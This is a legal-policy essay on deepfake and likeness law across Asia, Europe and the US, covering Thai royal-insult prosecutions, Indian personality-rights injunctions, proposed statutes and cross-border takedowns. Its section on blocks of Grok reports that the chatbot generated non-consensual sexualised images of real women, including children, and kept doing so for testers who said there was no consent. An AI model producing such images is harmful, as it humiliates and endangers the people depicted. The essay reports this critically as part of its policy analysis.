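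The Thanathorn judgment shows that accuracy can help a defendant, but Section 112 has no express exemption for true statements or good-faith criticism. Reformers tried and failed to add one in 2011 and 2021. Defendants also struggle to prove their facts. FIDH reports that judges have refused to order the release of travel records and budget documents, citing the constitutional rule against accusing the king.

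This matters less for a deepfake than for a speech, because the events in the clip did not happen, but it matters a great deal for a documentary that uses AI to reconstruct real events. Such a reconstruction can break South Korea's election law during the 90 days before an election. In Thailand the risk would be permanent, and the maker might not be able to obtain the documents showing that the scene was accurate.

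### Edited pictures, and fakes that incriminate

Neither FIDH nor Thai Lawyers for Human Rights describes a Section 112 case that rests on an image or voice known to be AI-made. The nearest example is an edited picture that a woman named Warunee posted on Facebook. It showed King Rama X changing the seasonal clothing of Thailand's Emerald Buddha statue, with the statue wearing an evening gown from a princess's fashion brand. In June 2023 a court sentenced Warunee to three years in prison, reduced to a year and a half. It held that the picture made the king look "ridiculous and degrading", although it contained no insulting words about him.

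Nobody could have mistaken the picture of the gown for a real event, and the court did not need to ask whether it deceived anyone. The court would presumably have reached the same result if AI had drawn the dress. Other defendants have used no realistic imagery. One man received a two-year sentence for selling calendars with pictures of yellow ducks, a symbol of the protest movement, and a cartoonist received a suspended sentence for four satirical drawings. Singapore's deepfake laws, by contrast, require a court to consider whether people would believe the clip, and China's likeness right at least allows an argument about the public interest.

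A July 2026 regulation from Thailand's digital ministry lets officials act faster in urgent cases to suspend or remove online material that threatens national security, religion, the monarchy or public order. They could sensibly use it to remove a forged royal announcement within the hour, without sending anyone to prison. But Political Prisoners in Thailand's *Burnishing loyalist-royalist credentials?* (2026) notes that the regulation specifically lists material that makes fun of the royal family, so it applies to jokes as well as forgeries. Thai Lawyers for Human Rights and iLaw, another legal rights group, challenged the regulation in court on 14 October.

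A fake can also make the person it shows appear to have committed a crime. In December 2019 police detained a man for posting an image of the late King Bhumibol with a statement that the authorities considered insulting. The image included Thanathorn, then leader of the Future Forward party, who had just held a rally on a walkway in central Bangkok. Thai PBS World reports that the party's spokeswoman called the image a fake and said journalists could confirm that nobody had displayed it or made such a statement at the rally. It is unclear how the image was made, and AI may not have been involved.

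Police arrested the man who posted the clip and not the politician, which is somewhat reassuring. But Thanathorn was famous and had reporters as witnesses. A student whose classmate cloned her voice insulting the king would have neither advantage. Anyone who heard the clip could report her, and she might have to prove while in detention that she never said the words.

Courts do sometimes examine who was responsible for a post. Rukchanok Srinork, an opposition lawmaker, denies writing the two posts that led to her six-year sentence in 2023. On 23 November 2026, almost three years after she was sentenced, an appeal court upheld her conviction over one post but dropped the other, and her party's leader said the evidence for it was insufficient (Saksornchai (2026), in *Thai court upholds royal defamation conviction for opposition lawmaker*). She still faces three years in prison.

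A severe insult law may deter people from impersonating the king, as its defenders argue, but it also lets a malicious person do much more harm by impersonating anyone else. A deepfake of a shopkeeper insulting the king could put the shopkeeper in prison, whereas one that showed the shopkeeper insulting a neighbour would be a nuisance.

### Insult laws in Indonesia and Cambodia

In May 2025, Indonesian police arrested a student at the Bandung Institute of Technology over an AI-made picture of President Prabowo Subianto kissing his predecessor, Joko Widodo. They released her from detention within days. They relied on the country's law on electronic information because the new criminal code had not yet taken effect.

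That code, in force since January 2026, introduced an offence of publicly attacking the honour or dignity of the president or vice-president, with up to three years in prison. It is milder than Section 112 because it has no minimum sentence, exempts acts in the public interest, and allows only the president or vice-president to complain, in writing. A president who wants to punish a student over a rude picture must therefore complain in his own name, and voters can judge him for it. But a president is a politician, so the argument that a monarch stands above public disputes does not apply to him.

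Cambodia has had a royal-insult offence since 2018, and its authorities also arrest people under broader speech laws. *2025* (2026), by the Cambodian human rights group LICADHO, counts at least 82 people arrested and charged over their opinions in 2025, with 76 still in prison that December. Most had posted on social media about subjects such as the border conflict with Thailand. None of them was arrested for impersonation, so these cases provide no evidence about how Cambodian courts would treat a deepfake.

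### The dispute at the United Nations

UN experts and FIDH argue that Section 112 is incompatible with the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which Thailand has joined. Article 19 of the covenant lets a state restrict speech only through a clear law, and only as far as necessary to protect certain interests, including other people's reputations, national security and public order. Thailand may therefore have some law against defaming the king.

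The objection to Section 112 is that it is unclear and its penalties are too severe. The Human Rights Committee, the body of experts that monitors the covenant, said in 2011 that a law should not impose harsher penalties solely because of who was insulted, and that prison is never an appropriate punishment for defamation. Section 112 conflicts with both standards, since insulting the king carries at least three years in prison before any reduction, while defaming a neighbour carries at most two. A reader of the words "defames, insults or threatens" would also not expect them to cover a duck calendar. The UN's Working Group on Arbitrary Detention has published opinions on 14 Section 112 prisoners since 2012 and found all the detentions arbitrary.

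Quoting such criticism can itself be a crime. In February 2026 a Bangkok court sentenced the activist Pimsiri Petchnamrob to two years and eight months over a speech in which she repeated a UN expert's view that the law has no place in a democratic country.

The Thai government's reply has changed over the years. In 2011 it called the law a domestic affair that depended "solely on the decision of the Thai people". In 2016 it said it was "not ready" to accept recommendations about the law. In 2021 it rejected all 12 recommendations, and said it supported a balance between individual freedom and other people's rights, national security and public order. It has repeatedly told UN experts that the law is not aimed at curbing free speech. At the latest review, on 9 November 2026, eleven countries raised concerns, and Ireland and Canada asked Thailand to amend or abolish the law, according to Political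 Prisoners in Thailand's *Article 112 and the UN Human Rights Council* (2026).

The reference to balance fairly answers anyone who thinks speech should have no limits, but the government would still have to show that particular prosecutions were necessary. On 4 December 2026 a court near Bangkok sentenced a former factory worker to three years in prison for sharing a Facebook post in April 2020 that asked people to sign a petition about the monarchy's budget. He had shared it in a private group that is now geoblocked in Thailand (Political Prisoners in Thailand's *Palace budget 112* (2026)). It is difficult to see what disorder his imprisonment prevents six years after he shared the post.

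A narrower royal-insult law could still give defenders of the current one most of what they want. Thai legal scholars proposed in 2011 that only the office of the king's private secretary should be able to start a case, and in 2021 the Move Forward Party proposed giving that power to the Bureau of the Royal Household. Either change would spare the king from suing in person and stop people from filing complaints over personal quarrels. Legislators could then leave fake royal statements to the false-data offence, which already covers the dangerous ones.

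The government said in 2011 that the Thai people should decide, an answer that would be more persuasive if politicians could safely put the question to them. In January 2024 the Constitutional Court ruled that Move Forward's campaign to amend Section 112 was an attempt to abolish Thailand's system of government. That August it dissolved the party, which had won the most seats in the 2023 election. In April 2026 the Supreme Court accepted a case against 44 of the party's politicians for sponsoring the amendment, and they could be banned from office for life, according to Human Rights Watch's *Thailand 44 opposition politicians face lifetime ban from politics* (2026).

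## The case for narrow rights that leave satire and reporting free

Public figures can often silence a satirist with an ordinary civil order, without a law like Thailand's Section 112. Critics of India's personality rights accept that courts should stop fake endorsements, sexual fakes and impersonation, but they object to a general right over one's persona. They argue that the term "personality rights" covers several separate claims, each with its own limits, and that judges who rule without hearing the speaker remove lawful speech along with the fakes.

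Suppose an actor wants to remove a meme that uses his face to mock his latest film. If he sued for defamation, the maker could defend the joke as opinion. Passing off would require proof that viewers thought he was endorsing something. A publicity claim needs a commercial use, and a privacy claim needs an intrusion into his private life. He would probably lose on all four. But he would win a "personality rights" claim if the judge asked only whether people could recognise him.

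Kumar counts at least six distinct claims under the label and complains that celebrities' lawyers ask for the same sweeping order whatever the facts.

The claimants do have an argument. At a hearing in Karan Johar's suit, his lawyer Rajshekhar Rao said that platforms earn more as memes spread, and that Johar was entitled to stop anyone from using his face or persona without consent, even if he had ignored earlier uses. Meta's lawyer replied that Johar was dragging ordinary people to court for making a joke, as Srivastava reports in *Karan Johar moves Delhi High Court to protect his personality rights*.

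### The parody exception in the dolls case

Critics rely most on D.M. Entertainment v. Baby Gift House, a 2010 Delhi High Court case about dolls that resembled the singer Daler Mehndi. The court ruled for Mehndi's company but warned that too much emphasis on famous people's publicity rights would discourage free speech. It said that caricature, lampooning and parody, in forms such as newspaper cartoons, mime, theatre, films and songs, may draw on a celebrity's traits without infringing the publicity right. It added that these forms are not commercial exploitation in themselves, so a newspaper does not infringe the right merely by selling copies that contain a cartoon.

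The dolls were merchandise, not parody, so the passage did not decide the case, and a later judge could treat it only as guidance. The passage also concerns only the publicity right, so a claimant could still argue that a parody violated his privacy or dignity.

In all the court's examples, the audience can see that somebody is performing or drawing, but a viewer who sees a realistic deepfake without its caption may mistake it for a recording. The court's reasoning should extend to AI parody that viewers recognise as parody, but it is a poor defence for a clip that fools them.

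### Acharya Balkrishna's memes

Acharya Balkrishna is managing director of Patanjali, an Indian company that sells herbal medicines and household goods. The Supreme Court had issued orders against him and the company over misleading health claims. He asked the Delhi High Court to have memes, caricatures and news reports removed from Instagram, Facebook and Google. On 24 March 2026 Justice Tushar Rao Gedela granted most of his request.

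*A Course Correction That Wasn't* (Thakare, 2026) describes an injunction that barred the defendants from creating or sharing any content about Balkrishna on social media, websites or "any Artificial Intelligence program". The judge ordered the immediate removal of listed memes, caricatures and satirical posts, and told Meta to identify the people behind the accounts. Balkrishna had sued only the platforms, so none of those people could defend their work.

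Lawyers for the platforms objected. Meta's called the posts "pure parody or at best lampooning", Google's called the request "very dangerous", and both relied on the dolls case. According to Thakare, the judge's reasoning runs to a few paragraphs, cites no precedent, and answers the objection in one sentence, which describes some of the links as derogatory, defamatory and disparaging. The day before, Justice Gedela had told Balkrishna's lawyer that a public figure should "be ready for brickbats too", but the order does not include that point.

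Thakare opposes the order, and some of the posts may have contained false accusations that a libel court would condemn. But to stop the posts as libel before trial, the judge would have had to apply the strict test from Bloomberg v. Zee to each one, and nothing in Thakare's account suggests that the judge did. The subject also matters, since people were joking about a company's health claims after the country's highest court had criticised those claims.

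The Madras High Court has been more careful. In a case brought by T. Rangaraj, it declined to restrain news reports and discussion of a controversy because nobody was exploiting his identity commercially. In the actor Kamal Haasan's case, it restrained unauthorised merchandise with morphed pictures but expressly allowed satire and caricature.

Justice Gedela sounded much more cautious six weeks later. In a dispute between rival education companies over the identity of a student who had come top in a law school entrance exam, he said that treating every success as a source of personality rights would lead to "absurdity and incongruity" (Lokmat Times (2026)). His caution did not help the makers of the Balkrishna memes. He had told Balkrishna to add them to the suit, which was due back in court on 24 September. On 28 September, another judge put it behind three other cases.

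### Janhvi Kapoor's 6,884 links

The actress Janhvi Kapoor, Khushi's sister, asked the same court to act against 6,884 URLs. Her complaints included pornographic AI images, impersonation, fake booking agencies and chatbots. At the hearing on 11 August 2026, her lawyer argued that nobody else may exploit the attention her name attracts online. Justice Anup Jairam Bhambhani, who had limited Alakh Pandey's order the week before, asked whether she was sure that fan pages were her monopoly, since some of them might be satirical or critical. He asked the lawyers to help him bring "sanity to the concept of personality rights", according to LiveLaw. Meta's lawyer said many of the links were not obscene.

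The judge called the request "over-broad" and refused a blanket order, according to Thapliyal's *Delhi High Court Refuses Blanket Takedown Order* (2026). He told Kapoor's lawyers to sort the links into three groups:

- material that is pornographic or sexually vulgar on its face
- material that directly makes money from her personality
- material that uses her name and likeness indirectly to promote goods and services

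The judge ordered the immediate removal of 552 links that he found grossly vulgar or pornographic, about 8% of the total. He deferred a decision on the two commercial groups and made no general order against fan pages. Bar and Bench's *Delhi HC appoints advocate Gautam Bhatia as amicus curiae* says the removal order also covered directly monetised material, but Kumar, who cites the order by paragraph, says the judge deferred a decision on that material.

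Kumar explains why the two commercial groups need different evidence. Selling Kapoor's image raises a publicity claim, so the court has to ask whether someone has taken the commercial value of her identity. Using her name to promote another person's product also raises passing off, so the court has to ask whether buyers would think she was connected with the product.

Janhvi's lawyers also represented Khushi Kapoor, whose case was before a different judge that day. They did not press it until the next morning, when they limited their request to about 170 links. Kumar guesses that they had learned from Janhvi's hearing.

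The claimants' best reply is that sorting takes time, and even a few weeks' delay prolongs the harm to the woman in the pictures. On 3 September, 23 days after the order, Kapoor's lawyer said they had identified 1,400 links to sexually vulgar material and asked for an earlier hearing, as Thapliyal reports in *Delhi High Court Appoints Amici Curiae In Personality Rights Suit* (2026). If the 552 were among them, the first order had missed nearly 850. The judge agreed to hear the request that month instead of waiting for the main argument in October.

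But no judge could realistically have checked the original list, which would have taken about 115 hours at one minute a link. A blanket order would therefore have let the claimant's lawyers decide which links to remove, and they had put fan pages and pornography in the same suit. They could have sorted the links before filing and asked for the sexual material first, as Pandey's lawyers did with a much shorter list.

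Victims should not need a court for the obvious cases, since India's rules now give platforms two hours to deal with a complaint about intimate images. But platforms do not always respond. Another actress, Kriti Sanon, said she had complained to them before suing and heard nothing. A sensible court order would remove the links to sexual content already found, let the claimant send new ones straight to the platform, and leave everything else for a hearing.

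### Three questions in Aaradhya Bachchan's suit

Aaradhya Bachchan, the actor Amitabh Bachchan's granddaughter, first went to court in 2023, when she was 11, over YouTube videos that falsely reported that she was gravely ill or dead. Her suit returned to Justice Bhambhani on 13 August 2026. Her side argued that a family name can carry a reputation much as a trade mark does. He granted nothing that day and framed three questions instead:

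1. Can a family name acquire a reputation and count as intellectual property, and if so, how far does the law protect it?
2. If somebody spreads fake news about a person, which kind of intellectual property does that infringe, if any?
3. Can a court treat defamation, or another injury to reputation, as a violation of intellectual property?

The answer to the first question may be a qualified yes, because a family name can work as a brand when the family trades under it. The other two questions look much harder for claimants. A false report about a child's health does not use her name to sell a product, and the target's fame does not turn an insult into a trade mark dispute. These suits are brought as commercial intellectual property cases, so if the answer to both of those questions is no, many of the complaints would belong under defamation or privacy law.

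Aaradhya Bachchan's case shows the risk of relying on defamation law alone. Defamation law is a poor fit for a false report of illness, since being ill is no disgrace, and a court that only told her to sue for libel would leave her with very little. Privacy law is a better basis because a child's health is highly private. It would cover an AI-made video of her in a hospital bed without giving her family control over every mention of the name Bachchan.

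On 28 September Justice Bhambhani chose three suits to hear first: hers, Janhvi Kapoor's and the actor Vivek Oberoi's. He compared the law to a solid block from which he wanted to "chip off what I consider is not personality right", according to Srivastava's *Delhi High Court to decide personality rights cases of 3 celebrities together* (2026). Balkrishna's suit was among those that had to wait.

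He also asked that day whether somebody who takes and uses a celebrity's photograph violates her rights when the copyright belongs to the photographer, as Thapliyal (2026) reports in *Can Using Celebrity's Image Violate Personality Rights When Copyright Vests With Photographer?* Under China's Civil Code, the copyright owner still needs the consent of the person pictured to publish, subject to listed exceptions for reporting and other uses. An Indian court that adopted this rule without the exceptions would give actresses a veto over press photographs, including the premiere pictures on Khushi Kapoor's list.

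### The court's adviser, and the rulings since

Justice Bhambhani appointed the lawyer Gautam Bhatia as *amicus curiae*, an adviser to the judge who represents neither side, in Janhvi Kapoor's suit. The judge had asked whether celebrities, influencers and a senior lawyer who had also sued should all receive the same treatment. Bhatia answered in September that it depends on the claim. He said that how well known a person is matters if the complaint is that somebody exploited the commercial value of their image, but that the same rules should apply to everyone if the complaint concerns privacy, defamation or dignity.

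According to Thapliyal, he told the court in October that broad personality claims put free speech at risk, and that satire, memes and fan work deserve protection. His objection to standalone personality claims backed by broad John Doe injunctions is strong because a John Doe order is a remedy, and a judge cannot know what to forbid unknown people from doing until the claimant has identified a wrong. A stranger can obey an order not to sell fake bookings with an actor, but would have to guess what an order not to use the actor's persona forbids.

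A victim who faces hundreds of anonymous accounts can group them by what they did and prove one wrong for each group, so she does not have to plead a separate case against each account.

Justice Bhambhani does not appear to have answered his own questions yet, but Justice Purushaindra Kumar Kaurav of the same court has taken up much of the critics' argument. In an order for Kriti Sanon dated 29 October, he held that personality rights are not a single cause of action. Srivastava (2026), in *Delhi High Court protects personality rights of Kriti Sanon*, reports that the judge listed publicity, privacy, passing off, defamation, trade mark and copyright as distinct claims with their own elements, defences and remedies. He reasoned that the right of publicity cannot be merely part of privacy, because nobody can license a fundamental right, whereas celebrities routinely license their images.

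Sanon still got most of what she needed. The order covers obscene and morphed material, chatbots and voice models that impersonate her, false suggestions of an association with her, and unauthorised merchandise. It expressly excludes news, reviews, criticism, commentary, satire, parody, caricature and fan expression. The judge also said these rights belong to everybody, and fame affects only whether an identity has commercial value and how much its misuse costs. That is better for private people than the Delhi court's earlier suggestion, in Johar's case, that celebrity status confers the right.

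Anyone whose post is taken down can cite the exclusions in the order. However, the exclusions do not settle whether a particular post is satire, and a moderator may still decide that in a few minutes. The judge also gave platforms three weeks to hand over subscriber details and IP address logs for the listed pages, which puts lawful makers' anonymity at the same risk as the order in Raj Shamani's case did.

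Justice Kaurav's final decrees take the same approach. In October he decided the actor Arjun Kapoor's suit over unauthorised commercial use of his name, image and likeness, and ordered the removal of infringing links (Thapliyal (2026), in *Delhi High Court Decrees Arjun Kapoor's Personality Rights Suit*). Amitabh Bachchan's decree in November also concerned commercial use, and neither result depends on a general right to control one's persona.

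### Written exceptions in Denmark, the EU and the United States

In India, protection for satire depends on which judge hears the case. Legislators elsewhere have tried to write that protection into the law itself. The table compares the Danish draft of 2025, the EU's AI Act and the version of the NO FAKES bill that US senators introduced in April 2025, which would create a federal right against unauthorised digital copies of a person's voice or likeness.

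| Text | General rule | What it leaves free | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish draft | No sharing of realistic imitations without consent | Mainly caricature, satire, parody, pastiche, or criticism of power or society | Not misinformation that seriously endangers other people's rights or interests |
| EU AI Act | Professional users must disclose deepfakes | Evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional works may disclose discreetly | The user must still disclose |
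| NO FAKES bill | No realistic digital copies without permission | News, documentary, commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire, parody and fleeting uses | Not sexually explicit copies, or documentaries that pass off the copy as genuine |

The EU rule restricts speech least because it never requires consent. A comedian can comply by disclosing the fake, though national laws on the use of a person's image may still apply. The American bill does not accept a disclaimer as a defence. That is sensible for fake advertisements, which may still deceive people despite a disclaimer in small print, but it removes the simplest way for an amateur to show good faith.

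The Danish exception covers a broad range of forms, and the word "pastiche" could help people who make affectionate imitations. The effect of its limit on misinformation is harder to predict. A government might argue that a satirical clip of a minister announcing a bank holiday endangers the public if some viewers miss the joke. The draft reduces that risk by requiring serious danger, so confusion alone should not be enough.

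The American list is the most detailed of the three and the only one that names news reporting and documentaries. Under it, a broadcaster could show a deepfake without the consent of the person depicted in order to expose it as fake. Because the list is so specific, a use that resembles nothing on it, such as a fan's tribute, is harder to defend.

### Five invented fakes

A consent rule makes it unlawful to publish a recognisable AI copy of somebody who has not agreed to it. A harm rule requires more: the copy must deceive people to somebody's cost, humiliate the person sexually, or take the commercial value of their identity. Consider these five fakes, all published online without permission:

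- A comedian posts a video of a finance minister auctioning a railway station to passing tourists. Everybody sees that it is a joke.
- A swindler uses a singer's cloned voice to advertise an investment app.
- A student posts an AI nude of a classmate to a group chat, labelled "AI".
- A fan puts a film star into a scene from a film that the star once turned down, and earns nothing from it.
- A fake news report contains a retired judge's cloned voice criticising a recent ruling. She happens to agree with the criticism, but she never said it.

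| Fake | Consent rule | Harm rule |
|---|---|---|
| Parody of the minister | Unlawful without a satire exception | Lawful |
| Fake endorsement | Unlawful | Unlawful |
| Sexual image | Unlawful | Unlawful |
| Fan's film clip | Unlawful unless an exception covers it | Lawful, unless viewers think it real or it competes with his work |
| Fabricated quotation | Unlawful | Doubtful |

A consent rule and a harm rule would both prohibit the fake endorsement and the sexual image, the fakes that victims have the best reason to fear. The student's label makes no difference, because the picture is humiliating whether or not anyone believes it. The two rules would give different results if the student had kept the file to himself. A consent rule could be extended to cover making the copy, as in China, but under a harm rule it would be hard to identify any harm unless legislators listed making such pictures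 as one, as South Korea's have done.

With a satire exception, the two rules give the same result in the minister's case. The fan's clip is harder. The star turned down the part but now appears to have played it. The singer Tom Waits had a similar complaint, because he did not want to seem to endorse a snack, but his imitator was working for an advertiser. One fan's unpaid and clearly labelled clip does the star little damage, and a rule that forbids it would also forbid much of what people enjoy doing with films. The balance would change if a studio released the same scene and sold tickets. Sanon's order draws roughly this line by restraining merchandise and exempting fan expression.

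The retired judge's case shows a weakness in the harm rule. She has lost no money, nobody thinks worse of her, and a defamation claim would probably fail. Yet the public has heard her appear to intervene in a dispute that she chose to stay out of. A consent rule easily covers the fake, and a news exception does not protect its maker because no reporting took place. Defenders of narrow rights could close this gap by treating it as a harm to present a realistic fake as a genuine record of what someone said. The revised rule could also cover an invented quotation in print, which a right in one's face and voice cannot do.

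With that addition, and with good exceptions in the consent rule, the two rules would reach similar results in most cases, but they would still differ over who has to prove what. Under a consent rule, the claimant shows that the face is hers and that she did not agree, and the speaker then has to raise an exception. If the speaker is not at the hearing, nobody raises it unless a platform's lawyer or the judge does. Under a harm rule, the claimant has to explain at the start what is wrong with each group of links.

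Under either rule, Indian judges could get much of that benefit by requiring claimants to swear, before the court issues any order, that the listed links are not satire, criticism or reporting, and to explain why. For example, Balkrishna's lawyers would have had difficulty signing such a statement about a caricature.

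## Whether national orders can reach makers and hosts abroad

Whichever rule a country adopts, a court order helps a victim only if somebody obeys it, and the people involved in a fake are often in several countries. Suppose the singer in the invented investment case is Indian, a man in Cambodia clones her voice and uploads the advertisement to an American social network, and viewers in India lose their savings. An Indian court could make five kinds of order.

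| Order | Who has to carry it out | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the clip from viewers in India | The network, or Indian internet providers | Viewers can get round the block, and the clip stays up elsewhere |
| Remove it worldwide | The network | The network may refuse, and an American court may support it |
| Identify the uploader | The network | The account details may be false |
| Pay damages | The maker | A Cambodian court would have to enforce the award |
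| Arrest the maker | Cambodian police, unless he travels to India | Cambodia may refuse to hand him over |

Indian court orders are easiest to enforce against foreign social networks that have Indian users and advertisers to lose. These networks normally geoblock the clip, hiding it from people in India but leaving it up elsewhere. Smaller hosts have less reason to cooperate. In July 2025 the Delhi High Court ordered pornographic websites and social networks to remove sexual deepfakes of an influencer, and ordered Meta and X to disclose the offenders' details, according to Verdictum's *Delhi High Court Orders Takedown Of Deepfake Porn Targeting Influencer*. If a foreign site with no business in India ignores such an order, the court can do little except have Indian internet providers block the site.

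A name may not help much either, because a claimant cannot collect damages from someone with no known address. The heart surgeon Devi Prasad Shetty sued over several Facebook pages, and the Delhi High Court's judgment in *Dr Devi Prasad Shetty & Anr vs Medicine Me & Ors* (2026) lists the operators of two of them with the address "N/A". The suit dated from 2024, and the court decided it on 5 October 2026.

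### Worldwide removal and the Ramdev case

Swami Ramdev, the yoga teacher behind Balkrishna's company Patanjali, went to the Delhi High Court over videos based on *Godman to Tycoon*, a book about his life. The court had already restrained the book's publication because it found parts defamatory at first sight, as Barata explains in *Ramdev v. Facebook, Inc. (2019)*. Facebook, Google and Twitter were willing to block the videos in India but objected to removing them worldwide.

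In *Swami Ramdev & Anr. v. Facebook, Inc. & Ors* (2019), decided on 23 October 2019, Justice Prathiba M. Singh of the Delhi High Court held that the companies must disable material worldwide if it was uploaded from India. For videos uploaded abroad, they only had to block viewers in India. Under Indian law, a platform that receives a valid order must remove the material from the "computer resource" it controls or lose its safe harbour. She reasoned that this resource is the platform's whole network, so hiding a video uploaded in India only from Indian viewers does not remove it. Kini (2019) notes in *Indian Courts Can Pass Global Injunctions To Block Web Contents* that having the data on a computer in India would also be enough to require worldwide removal.

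The ruling makes some sense. Viewers can get round a geoblock with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a computer appear to be in another country, and platforms already delete posts worldwide for breaking platform rules. Linking the order to the place of upload also gives the court a reason to act, since the uploader broke Indian law in India.

However, the test works badly for impersonation. Because the Cambodian swindler uploaded his advertisement from abroad, the court would order it hidden only in India, and he could keep using the singer's voice to cheat Indians living in Dubai or London. Yet the court could order a parody of her removed worldwide if an Indian comedian posted it from Mumbai. A swindler in India could also use a VPN to make an upload look foreign. If courts elsewhere adopted the same reasoning, a Thai judge could order a joke about the king removed worldwide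 because its author posted it from Bangkok.

The companies appealed. The appeal judges declined to suspend the worldwide order but said the companies would not face contempt proceedings for failing to comply, Bar & Bench reported. More than five years later, Justice Rekha Palli's order in *Facebook, Inc vs Swami Ramdev & Ors* (2025) postponed the appeals from February to July 2025 because the companies' lawyer was unavailable. They were still pending in February 2026, and no ruling seems to have followed.

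Ramdev has stopped seeking worldwide removal for now. In Delhi High Court's *Swami Ramdev v. John Doe(s) and Ors* (2026), a suit over deepfakes and other material, his lawyer limited the claim to India because the appeals were undecided. A worldwide order should cover some of that material, such as a video in which Ramdev appears to endorse a brand of liquor. But Justice Jyoti Singh also ordered the removal of 12 posts on Facebook, Instagram and X with pictures of Ramdev receiving treatment from doctors. One caption called him a hypocrite because he had always criticised conventional medicine. X's lawyer had argued that such posts on its platform were commentary on Ramdev's own statements, including his description of conventional medicine as "a stupid and bankrupt science". Because the order applies only in India, people elsewhere can still read the criticism.

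Lawyers have since repeated the argument in a defamation suit by Himayani Puri, the daughter of an Indian minister. Her lawyer said a court can order worldwide removal of material uploaded from a device in India, while Meta's lawyer said the company could block it only in India. NDTV reports that the court made no worldwide order, and that links to reports from outside India would be blocked in India.

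### X's challenge to the Sahyog portal

Foreign hosts receive far more demands from Indian officials than from judges. Many arrive through Sahyog, a central government portal that authorities across the country use to send platforms takedown notices. X challenged the portal in the Karnataka High Court, arguing that Section 79(3)(b) of the Information Technology Act, which officials rely on, only describes when a platform loses its safe harbour and does not authorise anyone to block content. It said officials must instead use Section 69A, which has procedural safeguards.

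Justice M. Nagaprasanna dismissed the petition on 24 September 2025. He said no platform may treat the Indian marketplace as a "mere playground", according to Bar & Bench's *Social media can't be left in a state of anarchic freedom*. He also held that X, an American company with no registered office in India, could not rely on the constitutional right to free speech, which belongs to citizens. JURIST's *India dispatch* (2025) calls the reasoning weak because the constitutional guarantee of equality covers foreigners too, and another High Court had let foreign companies bring such petitions. The platform is often the only party that receives a takedown notice, so if it cannot argue that the notice violates free speech, probably nobody will before the post is removed.

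X has nevertheless obeyed most of the time. In its appeal, it said it had complied with 26,641 of the 29,118 removal requests (91.49%) that the government sent it in the first half of 2025, according to LexisNexis' *X Corp challenges legality of ‘Sahyog’ portal takedown process before Karnataka HC*. X offered the figure to show that it does not defy Indian law, but the figure also shows how much power a government has over a foreign host that wants to keep its local users.

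The government asked the Supreme Court to take over X's appeal along with three other cases, including one brought by the comedian Kunal Kamra. On 22 July 2026 the court halted all four while it considered the request, according to Bar & Bench's *Supreme Court stays High Court cases involving challenge to Centre's Sahyog portal*. The Bombay High Court then adjourned Kamra's case indefinitely. While the cases are on hold, the portal keeps running and the 2025 ruling stands.

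Other judges have pushed for wider use of the portal. In a public-interest case about deepfakes, the Gujarat High Court issued a direction that would require X to join the portal, and X asked the court in August to modify it (LiveLaw's *X Moves Gujarat High Court Seeking Modification Of Direction* (2026)). In October the Supreme Court said it hoped the portal would do much more against child abuse material. The same month a High Court held that natural justice requires telling users about takedown orders against them, although the rules do not, as Hindustan Times' *In spotlight after HC ruling* (2026) explains.

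Fast takedowns are also vulnerable to forgery, because a company with three hours to obey an official notice has little time to check who sent it. Late in October 2026, X received what looked like a Delhi Police demand to act against the accounts of two free-speech groups. X told an Indian court on 6 November that the police orders were fake, according to Reuters' *X says police order demanding removal of Indian free-speech groups’ accounts* (2026). X hides material only in the country that asks, as *Takedown requests on X against Indian accounts that document online censorship* (2026) notes, so a successful forgery would have left the accounts visible abroad, whereas under a rule of worldwide removal the forger could have silenced them everywhere.

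### What geoblocking leaves visible

In August 2020, Facebook blocked the group Royalist Marketplace for users in Thailand, a well-known Asian example of geoblocking. Pavin Chachavalpongpun, a Thai academic living in exile in Japan, had set up the group that April, and its roughly one million members discussed and joked about the monarchy. Thailand's digital ministry had demanded the block and threatened Facebook with legal action. Facebook said the demand violated human rights law and that it was preparing to challenge it.

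People outside Thailand could still read the group, and Pavin could still run it from Japan. He opened a replacement almost at once, and hundreds of thousands of people joined within about a day. By hiding the original group, the government probably made it better known.

Critics of worldwide orders can fairly cite this case, because a global removal would have let the Thai government decide what Thais in exile could read in Kyoto. But geoblocking does much less to protect local speakers. The members most at risk were inside Thailand, where they lost access to the group and could still be prosecuted under Section 112.

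Geoblocking is now routine. Surya and Usmani report that Meta restricted 5.44 million items in India in the first half of 2026. But a geoblock protects a victim only in the country where it applies. If a man makes and posts a sexual fake of a woman in Delhi, an Indian geoblock does not stop her cousins in Toronto from seeing it, and they may be the people she least wants to see it.

### The blocks on Grok

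Governments can also block the tool that makes the fakes. Around the start of 2026, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's xAI built into X, was undressing women in photographs at users' request and posting the results publicly. Some of the pictures were of children. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, Malaysia did so the next day, and the Philippines followed within a week.

The blocks were short and incomplete. The Philippines restored access after about a week, Malaysia did so on 23 January, and Indonesia did so on 1 February while warning that it could block Grok again. People could use a VPN throughout, and Grok's account on X continued to answer users in Malaysia because the authorities had blocked the chatbot but not X.

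The company first limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. On 14 January, while the blocks were in force, X said it had stopped Grok's account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, including for paying users, and would geoblock the creation of such pictures where they were illegal. Indonesia and Malaysia lifted their blocks after X promised or introduced further safeguards.

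Supporters of blocking can reasonably argue that three Asian countries achieved in weeks what thousands of separate complaints would not have. But regulators in Britain and California were investigating at the same time, so the result cannot be credited to the blocks alone. Journalists who tested Grok in early February could still get sexualised pictures of people, even when they told it those people had not consented. Under the promised geoblocking, a user in a country without a suitable law might still make a fake of a woman in Jakarta.

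India used its safe-harbour rules against X instead. In early January the IT ministry gave the company 72 hours to report what it was doing about the pictures. Officials later said X had blocked about 3,500 items and deleted more than 600 accounts. Lawful users kept access to Grok. Both methods depended on a single company with a large audience in the region, so neither would work against openly released models.

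### Judgments that stop at the border

Even a victim who wins damages may be unable to collect them abroad. The American SPEECH Act of 2010 bars American courts from enforcing a foreign defamation award unless the foreign law protected speech at least as much as American law does, or the defendant would have lost under American law. Congress passed it after a Saudi businessman won a libel judgment in England against the American author Rachel Ehrenfeld, whose book had sold about two dozen copies there. An award against an online platform must also be consistent with Section 230, the American law that generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post.

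A plaintiff might not avoid the Act by calling the case a likeness claim, because the Act's definition of defamation includes similar claims that speech was false, caused emotional distress or showed somebody in a false light. If an American made a deepfake of the retired judge criticising a ruling, any award she won over it would probably fall within that definition. An award against someone who sold T-shirts with an actor's face probably would not, since the wrong is unpaid commercial use.

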